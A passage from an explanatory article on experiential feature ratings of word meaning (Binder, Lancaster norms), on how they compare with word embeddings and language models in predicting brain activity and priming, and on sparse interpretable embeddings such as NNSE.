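| Benefit | 3.58 | 4.93 | 17.7 |
| Harm | 2.81 | 1.76 | 4.9 |
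| Pleasant | 3.94 | 5.48 | 21.6 |
| Unpleasant | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 50.9 |

Besides the contrast on Vision and Cognition, raters considered love more pleasant and beneficial than a dog. They thought a dog was more likely to cause harm, though love could cause some too.

The products show how much each feature contributes to the similarity between the words. Their sum, divided by the lengths of the two vectors, gives a cosine of 0.70 on these seven features. Benefit and Pleasant supply 77% of the sum, and without them the cosine falls to 0.38. "Dog" and "love" are therefore similar on this short list mainly because people find both pleasant and helpful. The same calculation works on an embedding, but the largest contribution might come from an unlabelled dimension such as "dimension 212", and rotating the space would change the contributions without changing the cosine.

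Binder and colleagues explain some less obvious similarities in the same way. When they grouped 335 concrete nouns by similarity, "camel" and "horse" ended up together, apart from other large animals. They are the only two animals on the list that people ride, though none of the 65 features is about transport. Both scored higher than the other animals on Lower Limb and Benefit. "Piano" formed its own branch among the instruments, probably because it scored higher on Lower Limb. These explanations came after the grouping, but anyone can test them by removing the features and seeing whether the groups change.

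The paper also uses the features to explain why "angry boy" makes sense and "angry chair" does not. Linguists usually say that "angry" requires an animate noun, which restates the fact without explaining it. When the vectors for the two words are multiplied feature by feature, the products average 3.26 for "angry boy", with high values on features such as Face, Speech and Human, and 0.83 for "angry chair". Across 116 nouns, the average was highest for people, much lower for animals and lowest for plants, which roughly matches the degrees of animacy that linguists find across languages. The paper acknowledges that the method, which ignores word order, can't explain why "lake house" works and "house lake" doesn't.

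### Separating categories

Binder and colleagues tested whether their vectors group words by category more clearly than LSA does. They computed the cosine between every pair of the 434 nouns, once with the rated vectors and once with LSA vectors cut to 65 dimensions. For each noun they then compared its cosines with members of its own category, such as animals or vehicles, and its cosines with all other nouns. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

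d = (mean cosine within the category − mean cosine outside it) / standard deviation

Both the rated vectors and the LSA vectors put members of a category closer together, but the effect was much stronger for the rated vectors (average d of 2.64, against 1.09 for LSA). LSA vectors with 300 dimensions did about as well as those with 65.

Part of this advantage comes from the choice of task and features. The researchers assigned the categories themselves, mainly by what kind of thing a word names, and several features measure something close to category membership. A word with a high Music score probably names an instrument, and one with high Speech and Human scores probably names a person. LSA compares words by the documents they occur in, so it tends to group words by topic rather than by the kind of thing they name. The study did not include skip-gram or GloVe, so it does not show that rated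 features separate categories better than word embeddings in general.

The researchers also grouped the items without using category labels. They used k-means clustering, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group have similar vectors. They tried 20 to 30 groups and reported the result for 28, without claiming that 28 is the true number.

Many of the groups matched familiar categories. All 30 animals were grouped together, as were 13 of the 14 body parts ("hair" was with the tools and furniture). All 20 musical instruments were in one group, which also included "megaphone", "television" and "cellphone". Fruit, vegetables and manufactured foods formed a single group. Vehicles split into loud and quiet groups, with average Loud scores of 5.30 and 1.96. Social events split into festive ones, such as "carnival", and verbal ones, such as "debate". People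 found the verbal events less pleasant but more beneficial.

The mistakes are also easy to trace to specific features. The vehicle groups include "river", "fountain", "fireworks" and "soccer", which the paper attributes to their high scores on Motion and Path. Some differences between categories depend on which words were on the list. For example, artefacts scored higher than living things on Large and Landmark, but the artefacts included many buildings.

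### How much of the vector comes from the brain?

Researchers used neuroscience to choose the questions, but people answered them with verbal judgements, and nobody measured their brain activity. A Colour score of 5 for a word would mean that people think of the thing as having a typical colour. Brain imaging can test whether the score also predicts activity in the brain's colour system.

Binder and colleagues accept that the ratings reflect "subjective judgments rather than objective truth" and expect the main validation to come from brain research. They average the ratings over many people, which should reduce the effect of individual quirks.

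Averaging cannot remove a bias that most raters share, and several of the questions are about the rater. Practice concerns objects "YOU have personal experience using", Self concerns the rater's self-image, and Near concerns what is usually within reach. The vectors therefore partly describe the lives of US-based online workers with an average age of 34. The paper's reason for including personal experience is that a pianist's brain probably represents "piano" differently from other people's, but averaging combines pianists' ratings with everyone else's.

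### Overlap between features

Some of the 65 features carry overlapping information. Binder and colleagues measured this overlap with mutual information, which is how much knowing one rating reveals about another. In their version, it runs from 0 for independent features to 1 for identical ones. The average over all pairs was only 0.049, but Pleasant and Happy reached 0.643, Small and Weight 0.344, and Taste and Smell 0.264. Groups of features also overlapped, including those concerning people (Face, Speech, Human, Body and Biomotion) and those concerning negative feelings.

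A factor analysis, which reduces the ratings to a smaller set of underlying variables, showed that 16 factors accounted for 81% of the variance among the nouns and verbs. The researchers suggest dropping either Pleasant or Happy as a first step. They kept all 65 features for their own analyses, arguing that the remaining variance reflects the complexity of concepts. Some of it could also be noise in the ratings.

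Overlap between features leaves each label readable but makes explanations less certain. If two words have high scores on Pleasant, Happy and Benefit, the cosine counts much the same judgement three times. The domains also have different numbers of features, so a simple cosine has 15 terms for vision and one for taste. Two features may correlate because they occur together in the world, since things with a taste usually have a smell, or because the raters were asked two questions that sound alike. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

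In *Reward as a facet of word meaning*, Giurgea, Pexman and Binney (2025) looked at three features that belong to a single factor in Binder's analysis: Benefit, Needs and Drive. In a preliminary test with 396 words, none of the three individually predicted how people performed on either of two word-recognition tasks. A combined score did predict how quickly people recognised words in one of the tasks, but it explained only 1% of the variance.

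### What the features leave out

The Binder features would probably separate "painter" from "violinist" better than traditional linguistic features would, since a violinist should score higher on Music and a painter on Colour. "Painter" and "sculptor" would be harder to separate. Among the rated words, the closest neighbours of "actor" are "artist", "reporter", "priest" and "journalist", so the features capture that an actor is a person with a public role but capture little about acting.

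Other neighbours show the same lack of detail. The nearest word to "airport" is "jungle", followed by "highway", "subway" and "zoo". The nearest to "bee" is "mosquito", but "mouse" and "snake" come before "ant". The vector for "blue" shows that colour is important to the word, but no feature records which colour it is.

Binder and colleagues say it is "not yet clear" whether their features can capture fine distinctions, and they give "male" and "female" as a harder example. Sensory, emotional and social experience might distinguish men from women, but the words also apply to plants and electrical connectors, and people's experiences of these have little in common. The researchers conclude that people learn much of their conceptual knowledge through language, with only an indirect link to experience. They still hold that this knowledge ultimately traces back to experience, but a vector of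 65 ratings does not include the intermediate steps.

Chersoni and colleagues call the Binder features "quite coarse-grained" but chose them to interpret embeddings. Production norms have more specific but less basic properties, such as "used for transportation", and no set of them matches Binder's mix of nouns, verbs, adjectives, and concrete and abstract meanings. The Binder features lack detail partly because they are more basic and apply to every kind of word.

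### Questions that do not fit the word

Binder and colleagues asked raters the same questions about every word, so some questions made little sense. They warned raters about questions such as whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration, and told them to answer these with 0 or "Not Applicable". They later converted every "Not Applicable" to 0. They justify using the same questions for every word by their hypothesis that all concept learning depends on the same set of brain systems.

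As a result, a zero can mean either that a feature is absent or that it doesn't apply. The paper suggests that "silence" is best represented by a zero on Loud, because the absence of sound is part of its meaning, but a word that has nothing to do with sound would also get a zero. A reader has to know the words to tell these zeros apart, because the numbers are the same.

The researchers left out Complexity for verbs, and Practice and Caused for adjectives, because these features made no sense there, so the table of 535 words and 65 features has 140 empty cells. They adapted the wording of the other features to each word class, which sometimes changed what the label means. A noun scores high on Landmark if the thing it names has a fixed location, while a verb scores high if the action involves using a mental map. The change is greatest for Caused, which measures how far the thing a noun names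 is the result of an earlier event, but how far the action a verb names will bring about a change.

Interpreting the values therefore requires the questions as well as the names. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page provides both, along with the ratings and a list of neighbours for each word.

### Fewer features, more words

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) uses a shorter list of features but covers far more words. It reports ratings for 39,707 English words and two-word phrases, enough to approximate an adult's full vocabulary.

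| | Binder ratings | Lancaster norms |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 535 | 39,707 |
| Features | 65 | 11 |
| Scale | 0 to 6 | 0 to 5 |
| Average raters per word | about 29 | about 18 for the senses, 19 for actions |
| What the question asks | How far people think of the thing as having a property | How far people experience the thing through a sense or body part |

Six of the Lancaster features are senses: touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and interoception, the perception of sensations inside the body. The other five concern actions with the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso. Raters agreed closely on each of the 11 features. Average values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. These values are more informative about single features than the profile correlation that Binder's team reported.

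Binder's Head feature includes the face, mouth and tongue, although the brain controls mouth movements separately from other movements of the face. The Lancaster norms separate the mouth from the head and also cover the torso and interoception, which the Binder list lacks. But they have no features for time, cause, social life or thought, and none as specific as shape or size. A reader can learn from them that people experience a rainbow only by sight, with a score of 4.68 for vision and 0 for the other senses, but not that it is large, bright or curved.

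The Lancaster features also overlap. Only 12% of the variance in taste is unique to it, compared with 43% for actions of the head. Vision is the strongest feature for 57% of the words, including some that are barely visual, such as "unbudgeted", which scores 1.35 for vision and 0 for every other sense.

Rating a large vocabulary also requires people to know the words in enough detail. In an earlier study that asked only how concrete words are, 90% of participants said they knew "languidly". When Lynott and colleagues asked about each of the senses, only 46% did. They suggest that detailed questions require a deeper understanding of a word, which makes people more cautious about claiming to know it.

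Newer rating sets also tend to cover a few features for many words. In 2025, Giurgea and colleagues published ratings of motivation for 8,601 English words. *SocioLex-CZ* provides ratings of social aspects of meaning for 2,999 Czech words and 1,000 images, and notes that earlier research concentrated on emotion and sensorimotor experience. *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension* covers six features for 17,940 items.

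Combining such sets is difficult because features with similar names can measure different things. For the motor feature in the set of 17,940 items, raters judged how easily someone could act out a word in charades. For Binder's Upper Limb feature, they judged how strongly a thing is associated with actions of the arm, hand or fingers. A word can score high on the first and low on the second. For example, "elephant" is easy to mime, but people rarely handle elephants.

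### Differences between raters

Similar questions can also produce different answers. Binder's question for Drive was about "someone or something that motivates you to do something". Giurgea and colleagues asked how strongly a word's meaning is associated with motivation, which they defined as a desire to achieve or obtain a goal. On the 529 words that both sets cover, the ratings correlated at 0.73, so they share 53% of their variance. Giurgea and colleagues suggest that their wording captures a wider range of motives. Part of the remaining difference must also be noise, and the two sets used different raters.

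People can also give nearly the same answers to questions that researchers intended to be different. In a pilot study of 60 words, Giurgea's team asked about pleasure, defined broadly to include more than emotional enjoyment. The ratings correlated at 0.93 with existing ratings of how positive or negative words are. The new definition had added little, so the team dropped the feature.

An average can also hide disagreement between raters. The unrounded Cognition value for "dog" is 0.3548, which fits a total of 11 points from 31 raters. Eleven raters might have given it 1 and the rest 0, or two might have given it 5 and 6 and the rest 0. In the second case, only two raters think of a dog in terms of its mind.

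This problem is worst in the middle of a scale, where an average can come from general agreement on a moderate score or from a split between high and low ones. *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words* found that when people rated how big things are on a seven-point scale, 27% of 5,553 words had standard deviations above 1.5. The motivation ratings varied even more, with an average standard deviation of 1.87, and people agreed more at the ends of the scale. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* reports a similar problem in earlier ratings of 400 words for the five senses. It attributes the problem to the question, because a scale from low to high implies that something can be "half-seeable".

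That criticism is less convincing for features that come in degrees, such as Loud or Pain. It applies better to Face, because a thing either has a face or doesn't, and an average near the middle of the scale may mean that raters had different examples in mind. Lynott and colleagues publish standard deviations and individual answers, so users of the Lancaster norms can check whether an average reflects agreement.

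Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between people. Muraki, Born and Pexman (2025), in *Grasping Variance in Word Norms*, tested the usual assumption that such differences don't matter. They asked people how easily they could use one hand to grasp the things named by 350 words, and measured how well and how vividly the same people could imagine movements. How vividly they imagined movements was related to variation in their ratings. If this holds for other features, an average rating describes a typical rater, and another person's concept may differ from it systematically.

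### One rating for every context

A person's own judgement also changes with the situation. Someone moving a piano cares more about its weight than its sound and may see it as more like a couch than a guitar, while someone listening to a band would see it as more like a guitar. Binder and colleagues propose that the brain adjusts a concept to its context by directing attention to some features, which strengthens them, and that features shared with the surrounding words strengthen each other. The published ratings for "piano" stay the same regardless of context.

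Raters saw each word in a sentence, which reduces the problem of words with several senses. The researchers wrote two sentences for each word, both using its most frequent sense, and each session used one at random. "Used" has two vectors, one as a verb and one as an adjective. But Chersoni and colleagues note that the sentences were not released with the ratings, so they could not give BERT the same sentences when they compared its vectors with Binder's. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, people instead rate ambiguous words within sentences, using the 11 Lancaster features.

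## Which kind of vector better matches brain activity and behaviour?

Binder and colleagues expected brain research to provide the main test of their features. Researchers have since used brain scans and response times to compare rated vectors with embeddings. Rated vectors have usually done better than static embeddings for single words, while combining the two kinds has worked better for sentences than using either alone.

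### Representational similarity analysis

A rated vector might have 48 numbers, an embedding 300, and a scan of someone's brain several thousand, one for each voxel (a small cube of tissue). Nobody can compare these number by number. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between words instead. It has three steps:

1. Compute the distance between each pair of words in the model, usually as 1 minus the correlation or cosine between their vectors.
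2. Scan people while they read the words, and compute the distance between each pair of activity patterns in the same way.
3. Rank the pairs in each set of distances and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

Here are the steps for "dog", "horse" and "piano", with invented numbers:

| Pair | Distance in the model | Rank | Distance in the brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, horse | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
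| dog, piano | 0.75 | 2 | 0.85 | 3 |
| horse, piano | 0.80 | 3 | 0.80 | 2 |

Dog and horse are the most similar pair in both the model and the brain, but the other two pairs are in reverse order. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Three pairs are too few to show anything, but a set of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 nouns give 44,850.

RSA involves no training, unlike the regression that Mitchell and colleagues used to predict activity from 25 verbs, so a model with many dimensions can't gain an advantage by having more weights to adjust. But RSA takes the distances as they are, so an embedding that mixes the relevant information with a lot of other information would score badly, even though a regression could pick out the useful part.

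Scores in real experiments are low because brain scans are noisy. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach with the same data, by measuring how well one person's distances agree with those of the rest of the group. The ceiling is often below 0.2, so a correlation of 0.1 can be a good result.

### Removing the overlap between models

Different models often make similar predictions. Horses and cows belong to the same category, look and move in similar ways, and occur in similar sentences, so a taxonomy, a set of ratings and an embedding will all place them close together. If the two words also evoke similar brain activity, that result supports all three models. Anderson, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *An Integrated Neural Decoder of Linguistic and Experiential Meaning*, compared word similarities from GloVe with those from the 65 Binder features and found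 a correlation of 0.2 across 29,161 pairs of words.

Partial correlation estimates how well one model predicts the brain once another model's predictions have been taken into account. For models A and B,

r(A, brain | B) = (r_A − r_B × r_AB) / √((1 − r_B²)(1 − r_AB²))

where r_A and r_B are the two models' correlations with the brain and r_AB is their correlation with each other. Suppose a set of ratings has a correlation of 0.20 with the brain, an embedding has 0.12, and the two models correlate at 0.60. Controlling for the ratings reduces the embedding's correlation to zero, because 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0. Controlling for the embedding leaves the ratings with 0.16. The embedding predicted the brain only as far as it agreed with the ratings.

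### Single nouns in the scanner

Fernandino, Conant and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding the Information Structure Underlying the Neural Representation of Concepts*, applied this method in two fMRI experiments, which appeared in a journal in 2022. They compared six models:

| Kind of information | Models |
|---|---|
| Taxonomic | WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories; a set of categories made for the experiment |
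| Experiential | Exp48, a selection of 48 Binder features; SM8, eight ratings covering five senses and actions of the hand, foot and mouth |
| Distributional | word2vec; GloVe |

The first experiment had eight participants and 300 nouns, ranging from "elephant" to "fate". The second had 36 participants and 320 nouns, half naming objects and half naming events. Participants saw one noun at a time and rated how often they encountered what it named in daily life. The researchers then analysed activity in a network of brain regions that earlier studies had linked to word meaning.

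Exp48 matched brain activity best in both experiments, even though the custom categories had an advantage in the first, where the researchers had tried 18 versions on the brain data and kept the best. Exp48 was also the only model that still predicted the similarity of activity patterns across the full set of nouns after the researchers controlled for all the other models. When they left Exp48 out and controlled for the remaining models, the eight ratings in SM8 still predicted activity, but word2vec and GloVe did not.

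The one exception was event nouns, for which GloVe kept a weak but statistically significant correlation after the researchers controlled for Exp48. Fernandino and Conant later found that Exp48 explained everything the distributional models did, plus another 17% of the variance that any model could have explained.

This is good evidence that activity in these regions reflects experience, but weaker evidence that it doesn't reflect patterns of word use. If two models measure the same underlying similarities, partial correlation will favour the more accurate one. The task may also have improved the ratings' match with brain activity, since people had to think about meeting each thing in their own lives. The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. According to the first version, the brain "primarily encodes information about features of experience". In the January 2022 version,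 Fernandino, Tong and colleagues wrote that concept representations are based "at least in part" on experiential information, and reported "little evidence" for independent distributional organisation.

The ratings also did well despite being coarse, and Fernandino and colleagues expect that more detailed features would match the brain better.

### Response times

Reading "rat" is slightly faster just after seeing "mouse", an effect that psychologists call priming. Fernandino and Conant used it to repeat the comparison without a scanner. Thirty-one people saw a noun for 150 milliseconds, then a row of hash marks for 50 milliseconds, then a string of letters, and pressed a key to indicate whether the letters formed a real word. Each of 210 target nouns came up in two sessions about a week apart, with a different prime each time. Priming was the difference between the two response times, and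 each model predicted it as

P = similarity(target, prime B) − similarity(target, prime A)

Fernandino and Conant tested two experiential models (Exp48 and nine of the Lancaster ratings), five distributional models and three taxonomic ones. All ten predicted priming better than chance. Exp48 did best, accounting for 27% of the variance in the group's average priming. When the researchers controlled for Exp48, none of the distributional or taxonomic models correlated significantly with priming. Exp48 still predicted priming when they controlled for all eight at once. They found no sign that distributional models did better on abstract words, though only 53 of the targets were abstract.

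Ratings may have an unfair advantage because they come from people thinking about meaning. To test this, Fernandino and Conant built a control model from 12 other ratings that they judged not to correspond to major brain systems. It predicted priming, but less well than the nine Lancaster ratings did, so asking people about meaning isn't enough by itself to explain the Lancaster ratings' performance. However, seven of the 12 control ratings, including Number, Path, Dark and Happy, share names with Binder features. The result therefore supports a selection from Binder's list more than it supports all 65.

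Being readable also does not guarantee that features predict behaviour well. The production norms collected by McRae's team predicted priming on their own, but not after the researchers controlled for GloVe, fastText (a later relative of word2vec), WordNet or Exp48. People may list the properties that distinguish a word from other words, which are not necessarily the ones that affect how quickly they recognise it.

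### Sentences

For sentences, embeddings contributed something that ratings did not. Anderson and colleagues analysed scans of 14 people reading 240 short sentences, such as "The flood was dangerous". They represented each sentence as the sum of its content words' vectors, using either GloVe or all 65 Binder features. This method ignores word order but has worked reasonably well in earlier studies.

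They tested the models by decoding, or working out from brain activity which sentence a person had read. For each pair of test sentences, they computed each sentence's similarity to about 218 other sentences, both in the model and in the brain activity. They then checked whether the model and brain similarities matched better when the two test sentences were paired correctly than when they were swapped. Guessing would be right half the time. To make sure the method worked for new words, they removed any comparison sentence that shared a content word with the test pair.

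GloVe and the ratings were about equally accurate, and combining them was significantly more accurate than using either alone. Anderson and colleagues then divided up the variance that the models explained:

shared = R²(text) + R²(ratings) − R²(both together)

The researchers found that about half of the explained variance was shared between the ratings and GloVe, while 40% came only from the ratings and 10% only from GloVe. For example, if GloVe explained 6% of the variance, the ratings explained 9% and the two together explained 10%, then 5% would be shared, 4% would come only from the ratings and 1% only from GloVe. Partial correlations for both models were above zero.

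GloVe helped more with sentences that contained an abstract word, but the effect was small, with an average correlation of −0.08 between concreteness and improvement. The ratings seemed to help more with concrete sentences, but this effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

It is unclear why GloVe added something for sentences but almost nothing for single nouns. Reading a sentence may depend more on knowledge of how words go together, which embeddings record directly. The difference could also arise because the experiments used different tasks and different selections of Binder features. Both models missed a lot. Other people's brain activity was a better guide to what a person had read than the two models combined, especially for sentences with abstract words, although some of that advantage could come from spelling or grammar.

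### Results that favour embeddings

The better model can also depend on the part of the brain. Carota, Nili and colleagues (2023), in *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, scanned 23 people who silently read 96 words for actions, tools, animals and food while watching for spelling mistakes. The researchers compared GloVe with 11 ratings of properties such as colour, shape and arm movement, and with an average of the two models' distances. The correlations in three regions of the left hemisphere were:

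| Region | Ratings | GloVe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal cortex, front part | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 0.029 | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Angular gyrus | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

GloVe did significantly better in the frontal region, and the ratings did significantly better in the temporal region. For action words, the two models did about equally well. For object words, only the ratings and the combined model matched activity in several regions at the back of the brain. Carota and colleagues suggest that GloVe works well for verbs because the words around a verb give a lot of information about it, for example that drinking requires a living thing and a liquid.

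These correlations are very small. The ratings were less detailed than Exp48, so GloVe's advantage in the frontal region could reflect information that a longer list of features would capture. Raters judged what each word is "typically used to speak about", so their answers are partly judgements about language.

In an earlier study, *Experiential, Distributional and Dependency-based Word Embeddings have Complementary Roles* (Abnar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), an embedding performed best overall. The researchers trained a small network to predict the scans from Mitchell and colleagues' experiment with 60 nouns. The most accurate of the neural embeddings was a version of word2vec based on grammatical dependencies. Its context for a target word includes only words with a direct grammatical link to the target, rather than every word in a window. In "the dog by the gate barked", for example,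 the context of "dog" includes "barked" as the verb whose subject is "dog". The resulting vectors probably reflect what a thing does more than its topic.

The Binder ratings covered only about half of the 60 nouns, so the comparison used about 30 words. The order of the models also changed from person to person, so Abnar and colleagues avoided general conclusions about which was best. They found the differences in the models' mistakes more informative. For instance, the Binder ratings led to more confusions among body parts and insects than the dependency embedding did.

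### People with aphasia

In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same pattern holds in people who have trouble finding words after a stroke. Six people with aphasia and eight healthy adults looked at 57 pictures and silently thought of features of each thing shown. To reduce the influence of the pictures themselves, the researchers first removed similarities that an image-recognition network could predict.

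| Average correlation with brain activity | Aphasia | Healthy adults |
|---|---|---|
| Exp48 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| word2vec | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| WordNet | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Exp48's correlation was positive in all 14 people, and controlling for the other models barely lowered the average. When the researchers used Exp48 to identify which of two pictures a person had seen, they were right 71% of the time in the aphasia group and 69% in the healthy group, compared with 50% by chance. This fits the idea that people with aphasia can keep their concepts while losing access to the words.

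The result for Exp48 remained significant after correction for multiple tests in the healthy group but not in the aphasia group, which was too small for a fair test. With six people, the researchers' statistical test can't give a p-value much below 0.03, even when every person shows the effect. Asking people to think of features may also favour a model made of features.

### Embeddings from newer language models

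Most of these comparisons used word2vec or GloVe, which are older models, so the ratings may not outperform distributional information in general. Fernandino and Conant acknowledge that another kind of distributional model might explain priming that Exp48 does not. They add that researchers have tuned the embeddings for performance but not the ratings.

In *Navigating Brain Language Representations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the language models BERT and GPT-2. A model with only six ratings (vision, motor, social, emotion, time and space) predicted fMRI activity better than either of them, for both English and Chinese. But for single words, a model built from the similarities between words did as well as the six ratings, and for eye movements during reading, the best of their simple models was a PPMI table reduced by SVD, so the results don't simply favour experience over text.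 The six-rating model may also have benefited from its small size, because the English word scans covered 180 words, which is not much data for fitting hundreds of weights per voxel but plenty for fitting six.

Language models do better in more recent work. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* notes that several studies have found that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and modern chatbots, explain brain activity better than static embeddings do. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) identified regions that respond consistently to a concept however the experimenters present it. Language models predicted activity well in these regions, even in those that respond only weakly to language.

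*Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (2025) compared models trained only on language with models trained on both images and language. The language-only models were closer both to the Exp48 ratings and to brain activity, even though images might be expected to supply experience that text lacks. They also captured more brain-relevant information beyond what they shared with Exp48, which suggests that text can predict some brain activity that the 48 ratings do not account for. The language-only models' lead was smaller for concrete words but did not disappear.

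### From predicting the brain to explaining it

A model can predict brain activity without working the way the brain does. Abnar and colleagues point out that adding relevant information to a vector tends to improve its predictions, but that this improvement "alone doesn't imply that the exact same information is encoded" in the brain. When they reversed the test and predicted word vectors from brain activity, GloVe did best, and the dependency vectors, which had predicted activity well, were harder to recover. Grammatical information had helped predict brain activity, but the scans did not seem to contain it explicitly.

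*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) replaced sentences with pictures of what they describe and used vision models to compute vectors from the pictures. These vectors predicted activity in the brain's language regions while people read the original sentences. Accuracy rose with the number of pictures per sentence and sometimes exceeded that of language models. The vision models succeed because the pictures and the sentences have the same content, so their accuracy doesn't show that people understand a sentence by processing pictures as a vision model does.

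The same reasoning applies to ratings. If Exp48 predicts activity, the activity contains information that is related to experience, but the brain need not store it as 48 separate values. Fernandino and colleagues describe their models as accounts of information content, not of neural architecture. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) set a higher standard, calling an activity pattern a representation only if it serves to convey information within the brain's overall function. Showing that requires evidence about what the rest of the brain does with the pattern, which a correlation between two sets of distances can't provide.

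The priming result is a step in this direction because it concerns behaviour. Experiential similarity predicts how quickly people respond, so whatever it measures appears to affect performance. But the experiment varied which words people saw, not the features themselves, so response times could still depend on another kind of similarity that merely correlates with the ratings.

### Are sensory and motor features part of a concept?

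According to theories of embodied or grounded cognition, understanding a word partly consists of reactivating the experiences behind it, so knowing what "kick" means involves some of the same brain systems as kicking. Many studies have found that words activate sensory and motor regions, but in 2008 the cognitive neuroscientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that this doesn't show the activation is part of understanding. Activity could start in an abstract concept and spread to the sensory and motor systems connected to it. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated because they recognised a bell, although salivating was not part of recognising it.

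Fernandino and Conant reply with evidence about timing and task. People in the priming study were told to ignore the first word, which disappeared after 150 milliseconds, and deciding whether letters form a word does not require thinking about meaning. Experiential similarity still affected their responses, which makes it unlikely that they were deliberately imagining what the words referred to after understanding them. But activity can also spread quickly and automatically, so speed alone does not answer Mahon and Caramazza's objection.

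The location of the activity in the fMRI experiments is more relevant, because Exp48 matched patterns in association areas, which combine information from several senses, as well as in sensory and motor cortex. If experience mattered only through activity that spreads outward from abstract concepts, we would not expect experiential similarity to be the best predictor in the areas thought to hold those concepts. Fernandino and colleagues conclude that these areas encode experiential information directly.

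A defender of abstract concepts can still accept that result. An abstract concept of a piano would presumably include the fact that pianos make sound, and concepts that store such facts would have much the same similarities as the ratings. The two views disagree about whether the brain records that a piano has a sound or partly recreates the sound, but RSA detects the same similarities in both cases. In *Indirect experiential grounding*, activity in visual and motor cortex reflected the similarity of abstract scientific concepts, which also fits both views. Understanding these concepts might depend on sensory and motor systems, or activity might spread to those systems from an abstract concept.

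Evidence from brain damage or interference would be more decisive. If disrupting the motor system made people worse at understanding action words in particular, motor activity would have to contribute to that understanding. Sceptics note that people born with sensory or motor impairments show no obvious deficits in word meaning. But they might learn the same meanings through other senses and language.

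### What labels add to a prediction

If an experimenter only wants to identify which word someone is reading, labelled features have no advantage over an embedding that works equally well. Labels matter when the aim is to find out why the prediction works, but a high RSA score for a whole set of ratings is not enough by itself to explain this. The priming study compared words by cosine, so rotating the Exp48 vectors would not change the score, even though the individual coordinates would no longer be interpretable.

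The labels help when researchers divide the features into groups. SM8 did worse than Exp48 in many regions, which suggests that the brain's response depends on more than the main senses and types of action. Carota and colleagues separated their action ratings from their visual ones. In parts of the frontal cortex involved in movement, the action ratings matched activity better for action words than for object words. In the fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising things by sight, the visual ratings showed the opposite pattern. The researchers could use the labels to decide which features to test and where to look, whereas nobody could pick out a set of visual coordinates in GloVe in advance.

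Researchers can also look for readable features inside a language model after training it. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used a method that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features predicted brain responses to stories almost as well as the original activity did, and a small number of them were useful across several language regions. However, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for. The meaning of a Binder feature such as Colour is already known, so a researcher can choose words that differ in their Colour ratings but are otherwise alike, and check whether activity in the brain's colour system differs too.

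## Can the dimensions of a word embedding be made readable?

Several methods build word vectors with readable dimensions from text alone, without human ratings or descriptions of words. Most make the vectors longer and set most values to zero, so each dimension applies to a limited group of words, and people can often see what those words have in common. Researchers later used similar methods to study language models, although work from 2026 suggests many units inside those models are readable without such methods.

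### The word intrusion test

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion test in 2009 to check whether people could make sense of topic models. Murphy and colleagues applied it to word vectors in 2012. For each dimension, they took the five words with the highest values and added an intruder. This was a word from the bottom half of the dimension's ranking that was also in the top 10% on some other dimension, which ruled out words with low values everywhere. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. One set was

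bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet

where the intruder is "quickly". Three paid workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. A dimension is coherent, on this test, if people can find its intruder. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in six, or 17%. Later studies showed five words or four, which raises the chance level to 20% or 25%.

The example also shows a weakness of the test. "Quickly" is the only adverb in the set, so a person could pick it out from grammar alone, without noticing that the other words name parts of a house.

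### Non-negative sparse embedding

Murphy and colleagues wanted to know whether vectors could pass this test and still perform as well as SVD. Their method, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), starts with a table X that has one row of text statistics per word. It approximates each row as a weighted sum of a fixed set of patterns. The patterns are the rows of a matrix D, and a word's weights, in matrix A, are its new vector. The method minimises

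Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ )

where i runs over the words, no value in A may be negative, and no pattern in D may be longer than 1. The first term is the error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the word's weights multiplied by a constant λ, which was 0.05 in the experiments. Without the limit on length, the program could avoid this penalty by making the patterns huge and the weights tiny.

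The penalty produces exact zeros. Take a pattern of length 1 at right angles to the others, and suppose its best weight without a penalty would be x. The program now has to minimise (x − a)² + λa with a at least 0, and the solution is

a = max(0, x − λ/2)

When λ is 0.05, any weight below 0.025 becomes zero and the rest shrink by 0.025. A penalty on a² would shrink the weights without setting any of them to zero.

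It also means the vectors can no longer be rotated freely. The values of (1, 0) add up to 1, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose values add up to 1.41. The rotated solution fits the data equally well but has a larger penalty, so this objective, unlike skip-gram's, depends on the choice of axes.

Banning negative weights makes high values easier to interpret, because otherwise a word could have a high weight on one pattern and cancel most of it with a negative weight on another. Both constraints also fit the pattern Murphy and colleagues saw in production norms, where people list a few properties that a thing has and leave out those it lacks.

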